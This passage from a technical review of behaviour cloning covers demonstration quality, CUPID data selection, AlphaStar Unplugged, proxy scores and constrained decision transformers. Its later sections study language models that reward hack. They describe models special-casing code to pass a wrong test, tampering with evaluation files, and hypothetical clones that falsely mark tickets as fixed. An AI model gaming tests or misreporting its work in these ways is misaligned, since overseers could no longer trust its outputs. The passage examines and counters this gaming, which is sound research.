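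$$k(p) = \exp\left(\frac{c_0 - c_p}{\beta}\right)$$

Each test attempt could run for up to 200 seconds, and recording when it first succeeded made it possible to score the same policies under different time limits.

| Task | Worse demonstrations per better one, 25-second limit | 100-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Square nut | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| Moving a can | 1.88 | 1.61 |

On the square-nut task, policies trained on the worse pair's demonstrations succeeded less often within 25 seconds mostly because they were slower. After training on 100 demonstrations from the worse pair, policies succeeded 35% of the time within 25 seconds and 52% within 100, while policies trained on the better pair's demonstrations rose only from 55% to 57%. The policies had copied their demonstrators' pace. When they needed only one grasp, policies trained on the worse pair took 1.95 times as long to finish as those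 trained on the better pair, and the ratio in the demonstrations was 1.74. On the can task, slowness explains much less of the gap, most of which remained at 100 seconds.

What counts as a failure thus depends on the time limit. If a developer labeled the square-nut demonstrations by whether they finish within 25 seconds, at most 13 of the worse pair's 100 would fail, and none of the better pair's would. A filter would therefore delete few of the demonstrations that make the clone slow. With a 100-second limit, the developer might see little reason to filter at all, although the slower policies still achieve 26% fewer successes per unit of working time.

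#### Why mixing operators has a cost of its own

If each demonstration kept the value it has among others from the same pair, a half-and-half set would need

$$k = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/1.55} = 1.22$$

times as many demonstrations as an all-better set. It actually needed 13% more than that, and the excess stayed between 13% and 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. On the can task it was 9%.

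With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the mixed set did worse than the worse pair's demonstrations alone, at 47% against 52%. This is consistent with the finding that weak demonstrations help when a developer adds them to a good set. Adding them increases the total, but here the total stays at 100, so each weak demonstration replaces a good one.

Inconsistency between operators may explain the excess better than the training procedure does. The procedure draws short sequences from the recordings at random, so the longer, worse demonstrations supply 66% of what the mixed policy trains on. But when Guo and colleagues drew every demonstration equally often, the excess was still 14%. Operators who work at different speeds take different actions in the same situation, and this remains a problem even when the operators are experienced. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on just one of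 the better operators did better than a policy trained on both.

This harm does not show up in outcome labels, because it comes from combining demonstrations that may each be successful.

Worse demonstrations of the square nut task take 1.93 times as long to record. At the 25-second limit, it takes 1.55 of them to match one better demonstration, or $1.55 \times 1.93 \approx 3$ times the recording time. Collecting from the worse operators is therefore cheaper only if they earn less than a third of the better operators' hourly pay. With a 100-second limit, the break-even rises to 47%. These figures come from two people in each group and two simulated tasks, so they shouldn't be taken as a general rate for novices.

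### Labelling the learner's attempts instead

When all the demonstrations succeed, outcome labels can still help if they go on the learner's attempts. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use such labels to estimate which demonstrations make a clone succeed or fail:

1. Train a clone on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it, and score each attempt $+1$ for success or $-1$ for failure. They used 100 attempts in simulation and 25 on a real robot.
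3. For each demonstration, estimate how a little more weight on it in training would change the probability of the actions that the clone took.
4. Add up these changes, counting them as positive in successful attempts and negative in failed ones.
5. Delete the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train again.

For a demonstration $\xi$ and attempts $\tau$ of length $H$, the total is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau} \; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

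Step 3 supplies the inner term, which statisticians call an influence function:

$$\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top} M^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cloning loss on one recorded step and $M$ is the matrix of its average second derivatives over the whole dataset. The two gradients measure whether training on the recorded step would make the clone's later action more likely, and $M$ accounts for the effect of all the other examples. This avoids retraining the clone for every demonstration, though computing the scores still takes about as much computation as training a policy.

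Suppose every recorded claim in the refund office had passed its audit. The company could run the clone on new claims and audit those. If claims approved without being read often failed, the method would lower the scores of the demonstrations that taught the clone to approve them that way. The company would have to let an imperfect clone handle some claims, which it wouldn't have to do if it learned only from a fixed log.

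#### Human grades and the learner's results

On three Robomimic tasks, Agia and colleagues compared their method with deleting demonstrations in order of the operators' grades, lowest first. Deleting demonstrations this way raised the average grade of those that remained but lowered the success rate on two of the three tasks.

How much selecting demonstrations helped depended heavily on the task. Lifting a cube needed only about 15% of the demonstrations. On the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstration hurt performance, which fits the exchange rates above. Some demonstrations seemed to do harm on the two-armed task, where a policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations beat the published result for a much larger network of the same type.

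The grades were still informative. A variant of CUPID that also penalises demonstrations with erratic influence scores did best on these mixed-quality datasets, beating selection by grade in three of five settings. Selection by grade did as well or better in the other two.

The comparison included two other ways of choosing demonstrations:

| Method | What it needs | Which demonstrations it keeps |
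|---|---|---|
| DemInf | The demonstrations only | Those that make the data varied but the actions predictable from the situation |
| Demo-SCORE | Successful and failed attempts by the learner | Those whose situations look like the ones in successful attempts |
| CUPID | Any labelled attempts by the learner | Those that made successful actions more likely and failed ones less likely |

DemInf recovered the human grades best, but CUPID's selections led to equal or higher success rates. Demo-SCORE was fairly ineffective on the Robomimic tasks, where successful and failed attempts pass through similar situations.

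Agia and colleagues built two real-robot tasks that show clearer differences between the methods. In the first, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. The operator slid the bin in 80 demonstrations and picked it up and moved it in 40. Both techniques worked during recording, but at test time the researchers changed how the bin's weight was distributed, and sliding stopped working. The original clone always slid the bin and always failed. Demo-SCORE couldn't run because it had no successes to learn from, and DemInf gave the pick-up demonstrations lower scores because they were more variable. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the retrained policies succeeded 84–88% of the time.

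Nothing in the original outcome labels could have identified sliding as the mistake, because it became one only after recording had ended.

In the second task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different movement if another book lay on top. Most demonstrations with a white background had no book on top, so the clone learned to associate the white background with the simple pull. It succeeded 44% of the time. Demo-SCORE seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which appeared in the failed attempts. CUPID instead removed demonstrations of the simple pull against a white background, and success rose to 84%.

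With 25 attempts per policy, these figures have standard errors of up to 10 percentage points, but the gains are well above that. A bigger concern is that Agia and colleagues designed the tasks to show the weaknesses of other approaches and wrote their own version of Demo-SCORE. The method also doesn't determine how many demonstrations to delete, and on the square nut task, deleting almost none worked best.

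### Winners and losers in StarCraft II

Records of competitive games contain many failures, because almost every game has a loser. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents on replays of people playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight over a map. They kept games between players rated above 3,500, roughly the top 22%. Each game provides one episode per player, for 2.8 million episodes in all.

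They then tried filtering further by rating and by result, and measured how often the clone beat a strong opponent built into the game.

| Training data | Episodes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players above 3,500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players above 6,000, wins and losses | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| First row, then further training on wins by players above 6,200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

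Restricting the data to top players lowered performance by 19 percentage points, and deleting their losses lowered it by another 14. But the first filter also shrank the data by a factor of 43, and the second halved what was left. Mathieu and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller datasets. A separate test supports this explanation, since a clone trained on a tenth of the episodes did nearly as well as one trained on all of them, but performance fell sharply when the data was cut much further. The proper comparison would have been with random subsets of the same sizes, 65,000 and 32,000 episodes, because the filters might have helped when the amount of data was equal.

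The result alone is also unlikely to help much. The matchmaking system pairs players of similar rating, so the winner of a game is usually not much better than the loser. An average episode contains over 1,000 recorded decisions, and most of a top player's moves in a lost game are probably still better than an average player's.

The method in the last row of the table avoids losing data by using the filter only at the end of training. The kitchen robot benefited from the same order of training. But the final stage in the table's last row selected on both rating and result, so the five-point gain can't be attributed to either one alone. Mathieu and colleagues trained only one model for each row, so small differences are uncertain.

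They also used ratings without deleting any data. They gave the network the player's rating as an extra input during training and set it to the maximum at run time. This works like a return-conditioned policy, except that the rating reflects the player's results over many games, so it depends much less on luck in any single game.

Conditioning on the result of the game was less successful. Return-conditioned cloning, advantage-weighted regression, critic-regularised regression and batch-constrained Q-learning all failed to beat the ordinary clone. Agents trained with deep Q-learning never won a game against the built-in opponent.

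Game outcomes did help when Mathieu and colleagues used them more cautiously. They trained a value network to predict outcomes from the human games, then kept it fixed. Starting from the clone, they made recorded actions more likely if the predicted outcome improved afterwards and less likely if it got worse. The resulting agent won 98% of games against the built-in opponent, compared with 88% for the clone and 95% for the clone further trained on top players' wins. When they instead kept updating the value network to match the changing policy, performance improved at first and then collapsed.

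It is not obvious why this method worked and advantage-weighted regression did not, since both can use the same kind of value estimate. One difference is that the successful method lowers the probability of actions that turned out badly, while advantage-weighted regression only gives them less weight in training. Another is that the successful method changed only two parts of each action, the choice of command and the time until the next one, and left the rest as the cloned policy produced it.

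The agent had an Elo rating of 1,548 and the clone 1,380, a gap at which the agent would be expected to win about 72% of games between them. An agent that used the fixed value network to search ahead during play reached 1,578. The final version of the original AlphaStar, which had also practised by playing and used several orders of magnitude more computing power, reached 2,968.

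## How asking for high returns produces behaviour nobody intended

The goal in StarCraft II is to win, so an agent that wins more often is doing what its developers want. Most work has no score like that. A support desk might score its tickets by how quickly they close and whether the customer writes back, but these measures are only a proxy for solving the customer's problem. When a developer asks a policy for a high score on a proxy, the policy may copy the few people who gamed it, or do something that nobody in the record did.

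### Selecting on a proxy

Suppose a company has a record of 1,000 support tickets, 5 of which someone closed without doing the work. These 5 get the top score of 100 because they closed at once and the customer hadn't yet noticed. The other 995 scores are spread evenly from 0 to 90 and match the real value of the work. The real value of a fake closure is zero.

| What the learner copies | Tickets | Fake closures | Average score | Average real value |
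|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 0.5% | 45 | 45 |
| The top 10% | 100 | 5% | 86 | 81 |
| The top 1% | 10 | 50% | 95 | 45 |
| Only the top score | 5 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

The average score rises with every tighter selection. The real value peaks at about the top 10% and returns to its starting level by the top 1%. A return-conditioned policy with a target of 100 corresponds to the last row.

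Language models show the same rise and fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one reward model's score as the true reward, standing in for what people want, and trains proxy reward models on that model's preferences. Best-of-$n$ then has a language model write $n$ answers to each question and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In many cases, the true reward rose with $n$ at first and then fell. The problem was worse when the proxy had learned from labels with errors.

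Asking for less can help. In the same experiments, a softer version of best-of-$n$ favoured answers with high proxy scores but didn't always take the highest. With a suitable setting, it reached the same peak in true reward and then stayed almost level as $n$ grew. Finding that setting requires measuring the true reward of at least some answers. In some cases, the proxy was so misleading that true reward fell from the start, and it was best not to select at all.

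The company can't find the right cut-off from the scores alone, because the scores keep improving. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker marks a language model's answers during training. It argues that if the checker is the only source of feedback, nobody can tell from the training record which rewarded answers are correct, even if the record includes the model's parameters and gradients. At the support desk, somebody would have to reopen a sample of high-scoring tickets and see whether the work was done.

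### How far selection can multiply a behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a "quantilizer", which deliberately limits selection. It ranks the available options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of taking the best. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that might crash the stock market while maximising its winnings there, because avoiding a crash isn't part of its goal.

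The attraction of this approach is a simple bound. Let $B$ be any kind of episode, such as a fake closure. If a filter keeps a fraction $q$ of the record, then

$$P(B \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{P(B \text{ and kept})}{P(\text{kept})} \le \frac{P(B)}{q}$$

because the kept episodes of kind $B$ can't outnumber all the episodes of kind $B$. Keeping the top 10% therefore makes any behaviour at most ten times as common. In the support desk the fake closures reach this limit, rising from 0.5% to 5%, because all of them survive the filter. The same argument bounds the average of any harm that is never negative.

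Other kinds of selection have similar limits. Best-of-$n$ makes any kind of answer at most $n$ times as common, because the chance that at least one of $n$ answers is of that kind is at most $n$ times the chance that a single answer is. Selecting the episodes that reached a target return makes any behaviour at most $1/\alpha$ times as common, where $\alpha$ is the return coverage. Only 5 tickets in 1,000 scored 100, so asking for 100 can make a behaviour up to 200 times as common. Rare targets are risky because they allow this much amplification and because Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the shortfall also grows with $1/\alpha$.

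The bound holds even if nobody foresees the harm, but only if the harm is rare. If people had faked 10% of the tickets, a filter that keeps the top 10% could keep only fakes. *When to use quantilization* explicitly assumes that teachers may forget to penalise some possible failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. This seems reasonable for spectacular failures such as a market crash, but less safe for small dishonest habits, which can be common in an office because they don't lower the score.

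#### Why the bound can fail for a policy

The bound applies to episodes drawn from the record. But a policy produces new episodes one step at a time, and it can by chance reach situations for which the filter has kept almost no data.

Suppose a standard repair works on 500 of 1,000 tickets. When it fails, the clerk nearly always reports the failure, but in 5 cases the clerk marks the ticket as fixed anyway. If the outcome label is "marked as fixed", a filter keeps 505 tickets. Only 1% of these are false, as the bound guarantees. But the only response to a failed repair in the kept data is to mark the ticket as fixed. The repair will fail on half of all new tickets, and the clone will falsely mark those as fixed.

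The Bayes formula for filtered cloning shows what went wrong. If the policy sees everything that people acted on, the filtered clone changes the probability of an episode by the factor

$$\frac{p_{+}(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{P(\text{kept} \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(\text{kept} \mid s_t)}$$

When every action has a predictable result, the chance of being kept after an action equals the chance of being kept from the next situation. Each numerator therefore cancels the next denominator, leaving at most $1/P(\text{kept} \mid s_0)$, or $1/q$ if all episodes start alike. In the repair example, the terms don't cancel because the repair's result is random. From the start, 50.5% of episodes are kept, but after a failed repair only 1% are, so the factor for falsifying a ticket is 100. This raises falsification from 0.5% of tickets to 50%.

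Scoring actions by their advantage wouldn't solve this. After a failed repair the expected outcome is 0.01, so falsifying the ticket has an advantage of +0.99. A policy trained with advantage weighting at a temperature of 0.2 would falsify 60% of the tickets on which the repair failed. Either the label has to distinguish a real repair from a false one, or the developer has to check the policy's behaviour in situations where the filter removed many of the examples.

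### Targets that nobody reached

A return-conditioned policy gives each action a probability equal to how often people took it when they went on to earn the target return. If nobody earned that return, the probability is undefined. A neural network still produces an action, by extrapolating from the returns in its training data.

Suppose clerks spent 12 minutes on tickets that scored 60 and 8 minutes on tickets that scored 80, and no ticket scored more. A network that extends this trend in a straight line would spend 4 minutes on a ticket with a target of 100 and no time on one with a target of 120. Another network might level off and spend 8 minutes for any target above 80. Both fit the record equally well, but no clerk's work supports either network's predictions above 80.

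Asking for a higher return than any in the record can be harmless. Chen and colleagues set some Atari targets at five times the highest recorded return, and the Decision Transformer still played well. But a target that is ordinary for the record as a whole can be out of reach in a particular situation, and this problem is harder to notice.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2024) provide a useful test in *CtRL-Sim*, using recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They replayed the recordings in a simulator to work out each vehicle's actions and its rewards for reaching its goal, avoiding other vehicles and staying clear of the road edge. Their models then drove up to eight vehicles for eight seconds in each of 1,000 new scenes.

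| Model | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | Final distance from the recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without returns | 77.4% | 5.8% | 12.1% | 1.95 m |
| Decision Transformer, each vehicle's true return | 77.5% | 5.3% | 11.9% | 1.58 m |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 63.3% | 5.3% | 11.0% | 3.07 m |
| CtRL-Sim, returns shifted upwards | 72.9% | 5.3% | 11.0% | 2.04 m |

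The middle two rows use the same method with different targets. Asking every vehicle for the highest return in the data made vehicles reach their goals less often, although reaching the goal is one of the things that the return rewards. A likely reason is that many vehicles were in scenes where nobody could have earned that return. (The true returns come from the recorded future, so a developer couldn't use them in practice.)

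CtRL-Sim avoids asking for the same return everywhere. Like Chen and colleagues' route-finding model, it predicts which returns are plausible in the present situation and then favours the higher ones:

$$p'(G \mid s) \propto p(G \mid s)\,\exp(\kappa G)$$

This is the exponential factor from Kumar and colleagues' derivation, with $\kappa$ in place of $1/\lambda$, and the table uses $\kappa = 10$. The shifted policy collided and left the road as rarely as the Decision Transformer with the highest target, and it reached its goals nearly ten percentage points more often. It reached them less often than plain imitation did, but so did the same model without the shift, at 73.0%. The shift lowered collisions from 5.8% to 5.3% and departures from the road from 11.8% to 11.0%, and this moderate request for better driving barely reduced how often the policy reached its goals. The method assumes that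 the network predicts plausible returns accurately, and it does not protect against gaming.

### Asking for dangerous driving

Rowe and colleagues built CtRL-Sim partly to produce bad driving on request, because developers of self-driving cars want to test their cars against dangerous drivers. A negative $\kappa$ favours low returns. Each of the three rewards has its own return and $\kappa$, so a user can ask for more collisions without asking the vehicle to miss its goal.

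In one test, the model controlled a vehicle that interacted with a simulated self-driving car. The table shows how often the two collided.

| Model | $\kappa = -10$ | $\kappa = 10$ | $\kappa = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the recorded traffic | 10.0% | 8.7% | not reported |
| Also trained on simulated collisions | 33.8% | 18.5% | 12.8% |

Changing the request made little difference to the model trained only on recorded traffic. Rowe and colleagues point out that the recordings consist mainly of ordinary driving, so the model had few collisions to learn from. After the model had trained for another half an hour on 3,500 simulated near-misses and crashes, changing the request made a much larger difference.

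The disadvantage of training on everything is that a return-conditioned policy also learns the bad behaviour, most of which filtering would remove, and relies on the target return to suppress it. The target didn't completely suppress crashes in the model trained on simulated collisions. Even when the user asked strongly for safe driving, that model crashed more often (12.8%) than the original model did when asked for dangerous driving (10.0%). Anyone who adds failures to a training set so that a policy can learn from the contrast should therefore check whether the policy still produces them when given a high target.

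### Combining habits that were safe separately

Stitching can also produce a course of action that nobody intended. This was an advantage in the earlier example of telephone claims, because a learner that asked for a photo and then looked at it would succeed where every clerk had failed. Combining actions in this way is one of the main ways a learner can become better than its teachers.

Suppose some customers ask to change the bank account for a refund. Clerks always agree, then phone the customer to confirm before they pay. When the account hasn't changed, they usually pay without a call. Both habits are safe. But if the screen shows the account number and not when it last changed, it looks the same in both cases when it's time to pay. A learner rewarded for speed will accept the new account and pay without calling, so a thief with a stolen password could take the refund.

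No clerk ever did this, so filtering the recorded episodes could never reveal it, and the $1/q$ bound would put its frequency at zero. The bound doesn't apply because the clerks acted on something that the policy can't see. Better outcome labels wouldn't help much either, because the learner's estimate for paying without a call comes from claims where the account was an old one, and paying at once worked on those claims.

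The useful combination and the harmful one both arise because the learner assumes that what worked in a situation will work again, however the situation came about. This holds for a photo, which shows the same damage whether the customer sent it unprompted or on request. But it does not hold for a bank account, and the learner cannot distinguish the two cases unless the record includes the date of the change.

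Policies that take earlier steps as input are safer here. A Decision Transformer's input could include the account change from a few steps back, and it would have only examples in which a call followed. But for the same reason, it can't handle the photo correctly. A developer who expects a lot from combination may accept the risk and test the new combinations before use. Where an untested combination could do serious damage, copying whole episodes seems the better choice, even though it gives up some of the possible improvement.

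### Exaggerating what good actions have in common

In the RECAP method, a guidance weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy favours actions with a positive advantage mark. Suppose a share $q$ of the actions in a situation are positive. Conditioning on a positive mark then multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$. The guidance weight raises this ratio to the power $\beta$, so for weights of 1 or more the limit becomes

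$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{\beta}$$

If 40% of actions are positive, the limit is 2.5 at a weight of 1, about 6 at a weight of 2 and about 98 at a weight of 5.

For continuous movements, a high weight moves the policy away from the positive examples as well as the negative ones. Suppose people move a cup at 20 cm per second on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the movements marked positive average 23 with the same spread. If both sets follow bell curves, the guided policy's average speed is $20 + 3\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight. A weight of 1 gives 23, the average of the positive examples. A weight of 5 gives 35, which is faster than all but about one in 700 of the recorded movements. The data associate slightly above-average speeds with positive marks, but provide no evidence that moving this fast is good.

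Amin and colleagues saw aggressive movements at high weights, which is consistent with this explanation. They report that such weights can push actions to the boundary of what the policy has learned, but give no measurements. Their reward penalizes every step, which favours faster actions, so exaggerating the marks of a good action would exaggerate speed too.

They prefer a stricter threshold, combined with weights of 1.5 to 2.5 where that helps. After pre-training, they usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's attempts are positive, but they lowered the share to about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow. With a weight of 1, the 10% threshold has a limit of 10, about the same as a weight of 2.5 with 40% positive. The advantage of a stricter threshold is that the policy still imitates movements that a person or robot made. However, it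 works only if the value network can rank actions well enough to pick out the best tenth, and it leaves fewer examples to imitate.

Stronger requests had a similar side effect in CtRL-Sim. For the model trained on simulated collisions, raising $\kappa$ from 10 to 50 reduced the crash rate from 18.5% to 12.8%. But its speeds, accelerations and distances from other vehicles became less like those of real traffic, and the measured difference rose from 12.6 to 15.6.

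### Are clean labels enough?

Many of these problems would be smaller if a filter could remove every episode in which someone gamed the score. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which this still wasn't enough. It is filtered cloning with a language model as the demonstrator:

1. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems together with some tests, one of which was wrong. Code could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, which counted as a hack.
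2. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It then hacked 28% of the time.
3. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks.
4. They trained the model on the honest answers, but without the instruction to cheat.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on the same answers but kept the instruction in place, hacking fell.

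Their explanation is that the filter judged only the final code, but the answers also included the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. Training on these answers with the instruction removed taught the model to think about passing the tests on an ordinary problem, when it might not have before.

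According to the discussion under *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the experiment used only 146 training examples, and a manual check found two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. A few more could have remained. However, the researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where no judge is needed to tell a hack from an honest answer. The explanation is plausible but unproven until someone trains on the code without the reasoning, which the researchers agree would be a valuable test.

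Results on other models were mixed. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The researchers say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

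So clean labels helped when the training data kept the context in which the demonstrator had worked. A similar case with people would be a manager who tells clerks to pass the audit by any means. A filter can delete the fraudulent claims, but the honest ones would still contain notes about which claims the auditor tends to check. If the log omits the manager's instruction, a clone might learn that such notes are a normal part of the job.

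*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses the effect to counter gaming. Its method generates answers under instructions that discourage cheating, then trains the model on them as if the instructions had permitted cheating. The paper reports that this reduced several kinds of gaming, including special-casing code to pass wrong tests and overwriting the functions that evaluate the code. The method required no change to the labels or rewards.

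The effect of filtering also depends on how many bad examples it finds. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a programming testbed, cheating always means tampering with a file, so comparing the file before and after detects it exactly. The paper recommends filtering the fine-tuning data where such a check is feasible, and otherwise penalising detected tampering during reinforcement learning.

Filtering out only some of the bad examples may do very little. In one experiment in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model on 605 examples of cheating and an equal number of harmless ones raised its score on a 100-point scale of cheating from 20.9 to 63.5. Deleting 151 of the bad examples, a quarter of them, left the score essentially unchanged. Replacing the same 151 with honest answers to the same problems lowered it by 21 points, though that drop could be due to chance ($p =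 0.2$). If the result holds up, a company that can find only some of its fraudulent tickets would do better to have someone redo them properly than to delete them.

### Separate labels for harm

A single score can't express "work quickly, but never fake a closure", because enough speed can make up for some fake closures. An alternative, used by the constrained decision transformer, is to give each episode a second label that measures a particular kind of harm, and to condition the policy on both labels. At run time the developer sets a target return and a target amount of harm, and the policy subtracts each reward or harm from the matching target as it occurs.

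In the support desk example, the 5 fake closures would have a cost of 1 and all the other tickets a cost of 0. With a target score of 90 and a target cost of 0, the policy would imitate the best honest work. But a score of 100 with a cost of 0 never occurs in the record, so a developer who asked for both would again be relying on extrapolation. The labels also have to cover the harm, which here means somebody has to discover that the 5 closures were fake.

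A policy's actual cost doesn't always match the target it is given. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) tested constrained decision transformers after training, varying the target cost while asking for the return of the best recorded episodes. Depending on the task, the policies exceeded the target cost, stayed far below it and performed worse as a result, or exceeded it at some targets and stayed far below it at others.

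Wachi and colleagues propose to correct for this after training by adjusting the return and cost targets while leaving the policy unchanged. Their method runs the policy with different pairs of targets and measures the resulting returns and costs. From these measurements, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts what other pairs would produce and how uncertain each prediction is. The method uses these predictions to look for the pair with the highest return whose cost stays within the limit.

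Wachi and colleagues justify this with a theorem about the gap between the targets and the results. For episodes of $H$ steps and a record of $n$ episodes, the gap consists of a small bias, a random error proportional to $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ and a remainder that shrinks faster than the random error as $n$ grows. Under suitable conditions, the random error varies smoothly with the targets, so a trial at one pair gives information about nearby pairs. The random error also shrinks faster with more data than the bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which falls with the inverse fourth root of $n$. However, Wachi and colleagues make stronger assumptions about the network, and their result describes what happens as the record becomes very large.

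They prove from this that, with high probability, the method finds nearly the best targets and stays within the cost limit even while it is still trying targets out. The analysis of the gap assumes that actions have nearly predictable results and that the record covers the chosen combination of return and cost. The method also needs trials in the real environment, which a company with only a log of past work can't run.

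The limit applies to the average cost over many episodes. A support desk with a limit of 0.01 fake closures per ticket could still falsely close one ticket in a hundred, twice the rate of its clerks. If one bad episode could be disastrous, its cost label would have to be very high, and the record would have to contain enough similar episodes for the policy to learn how people avoided them.
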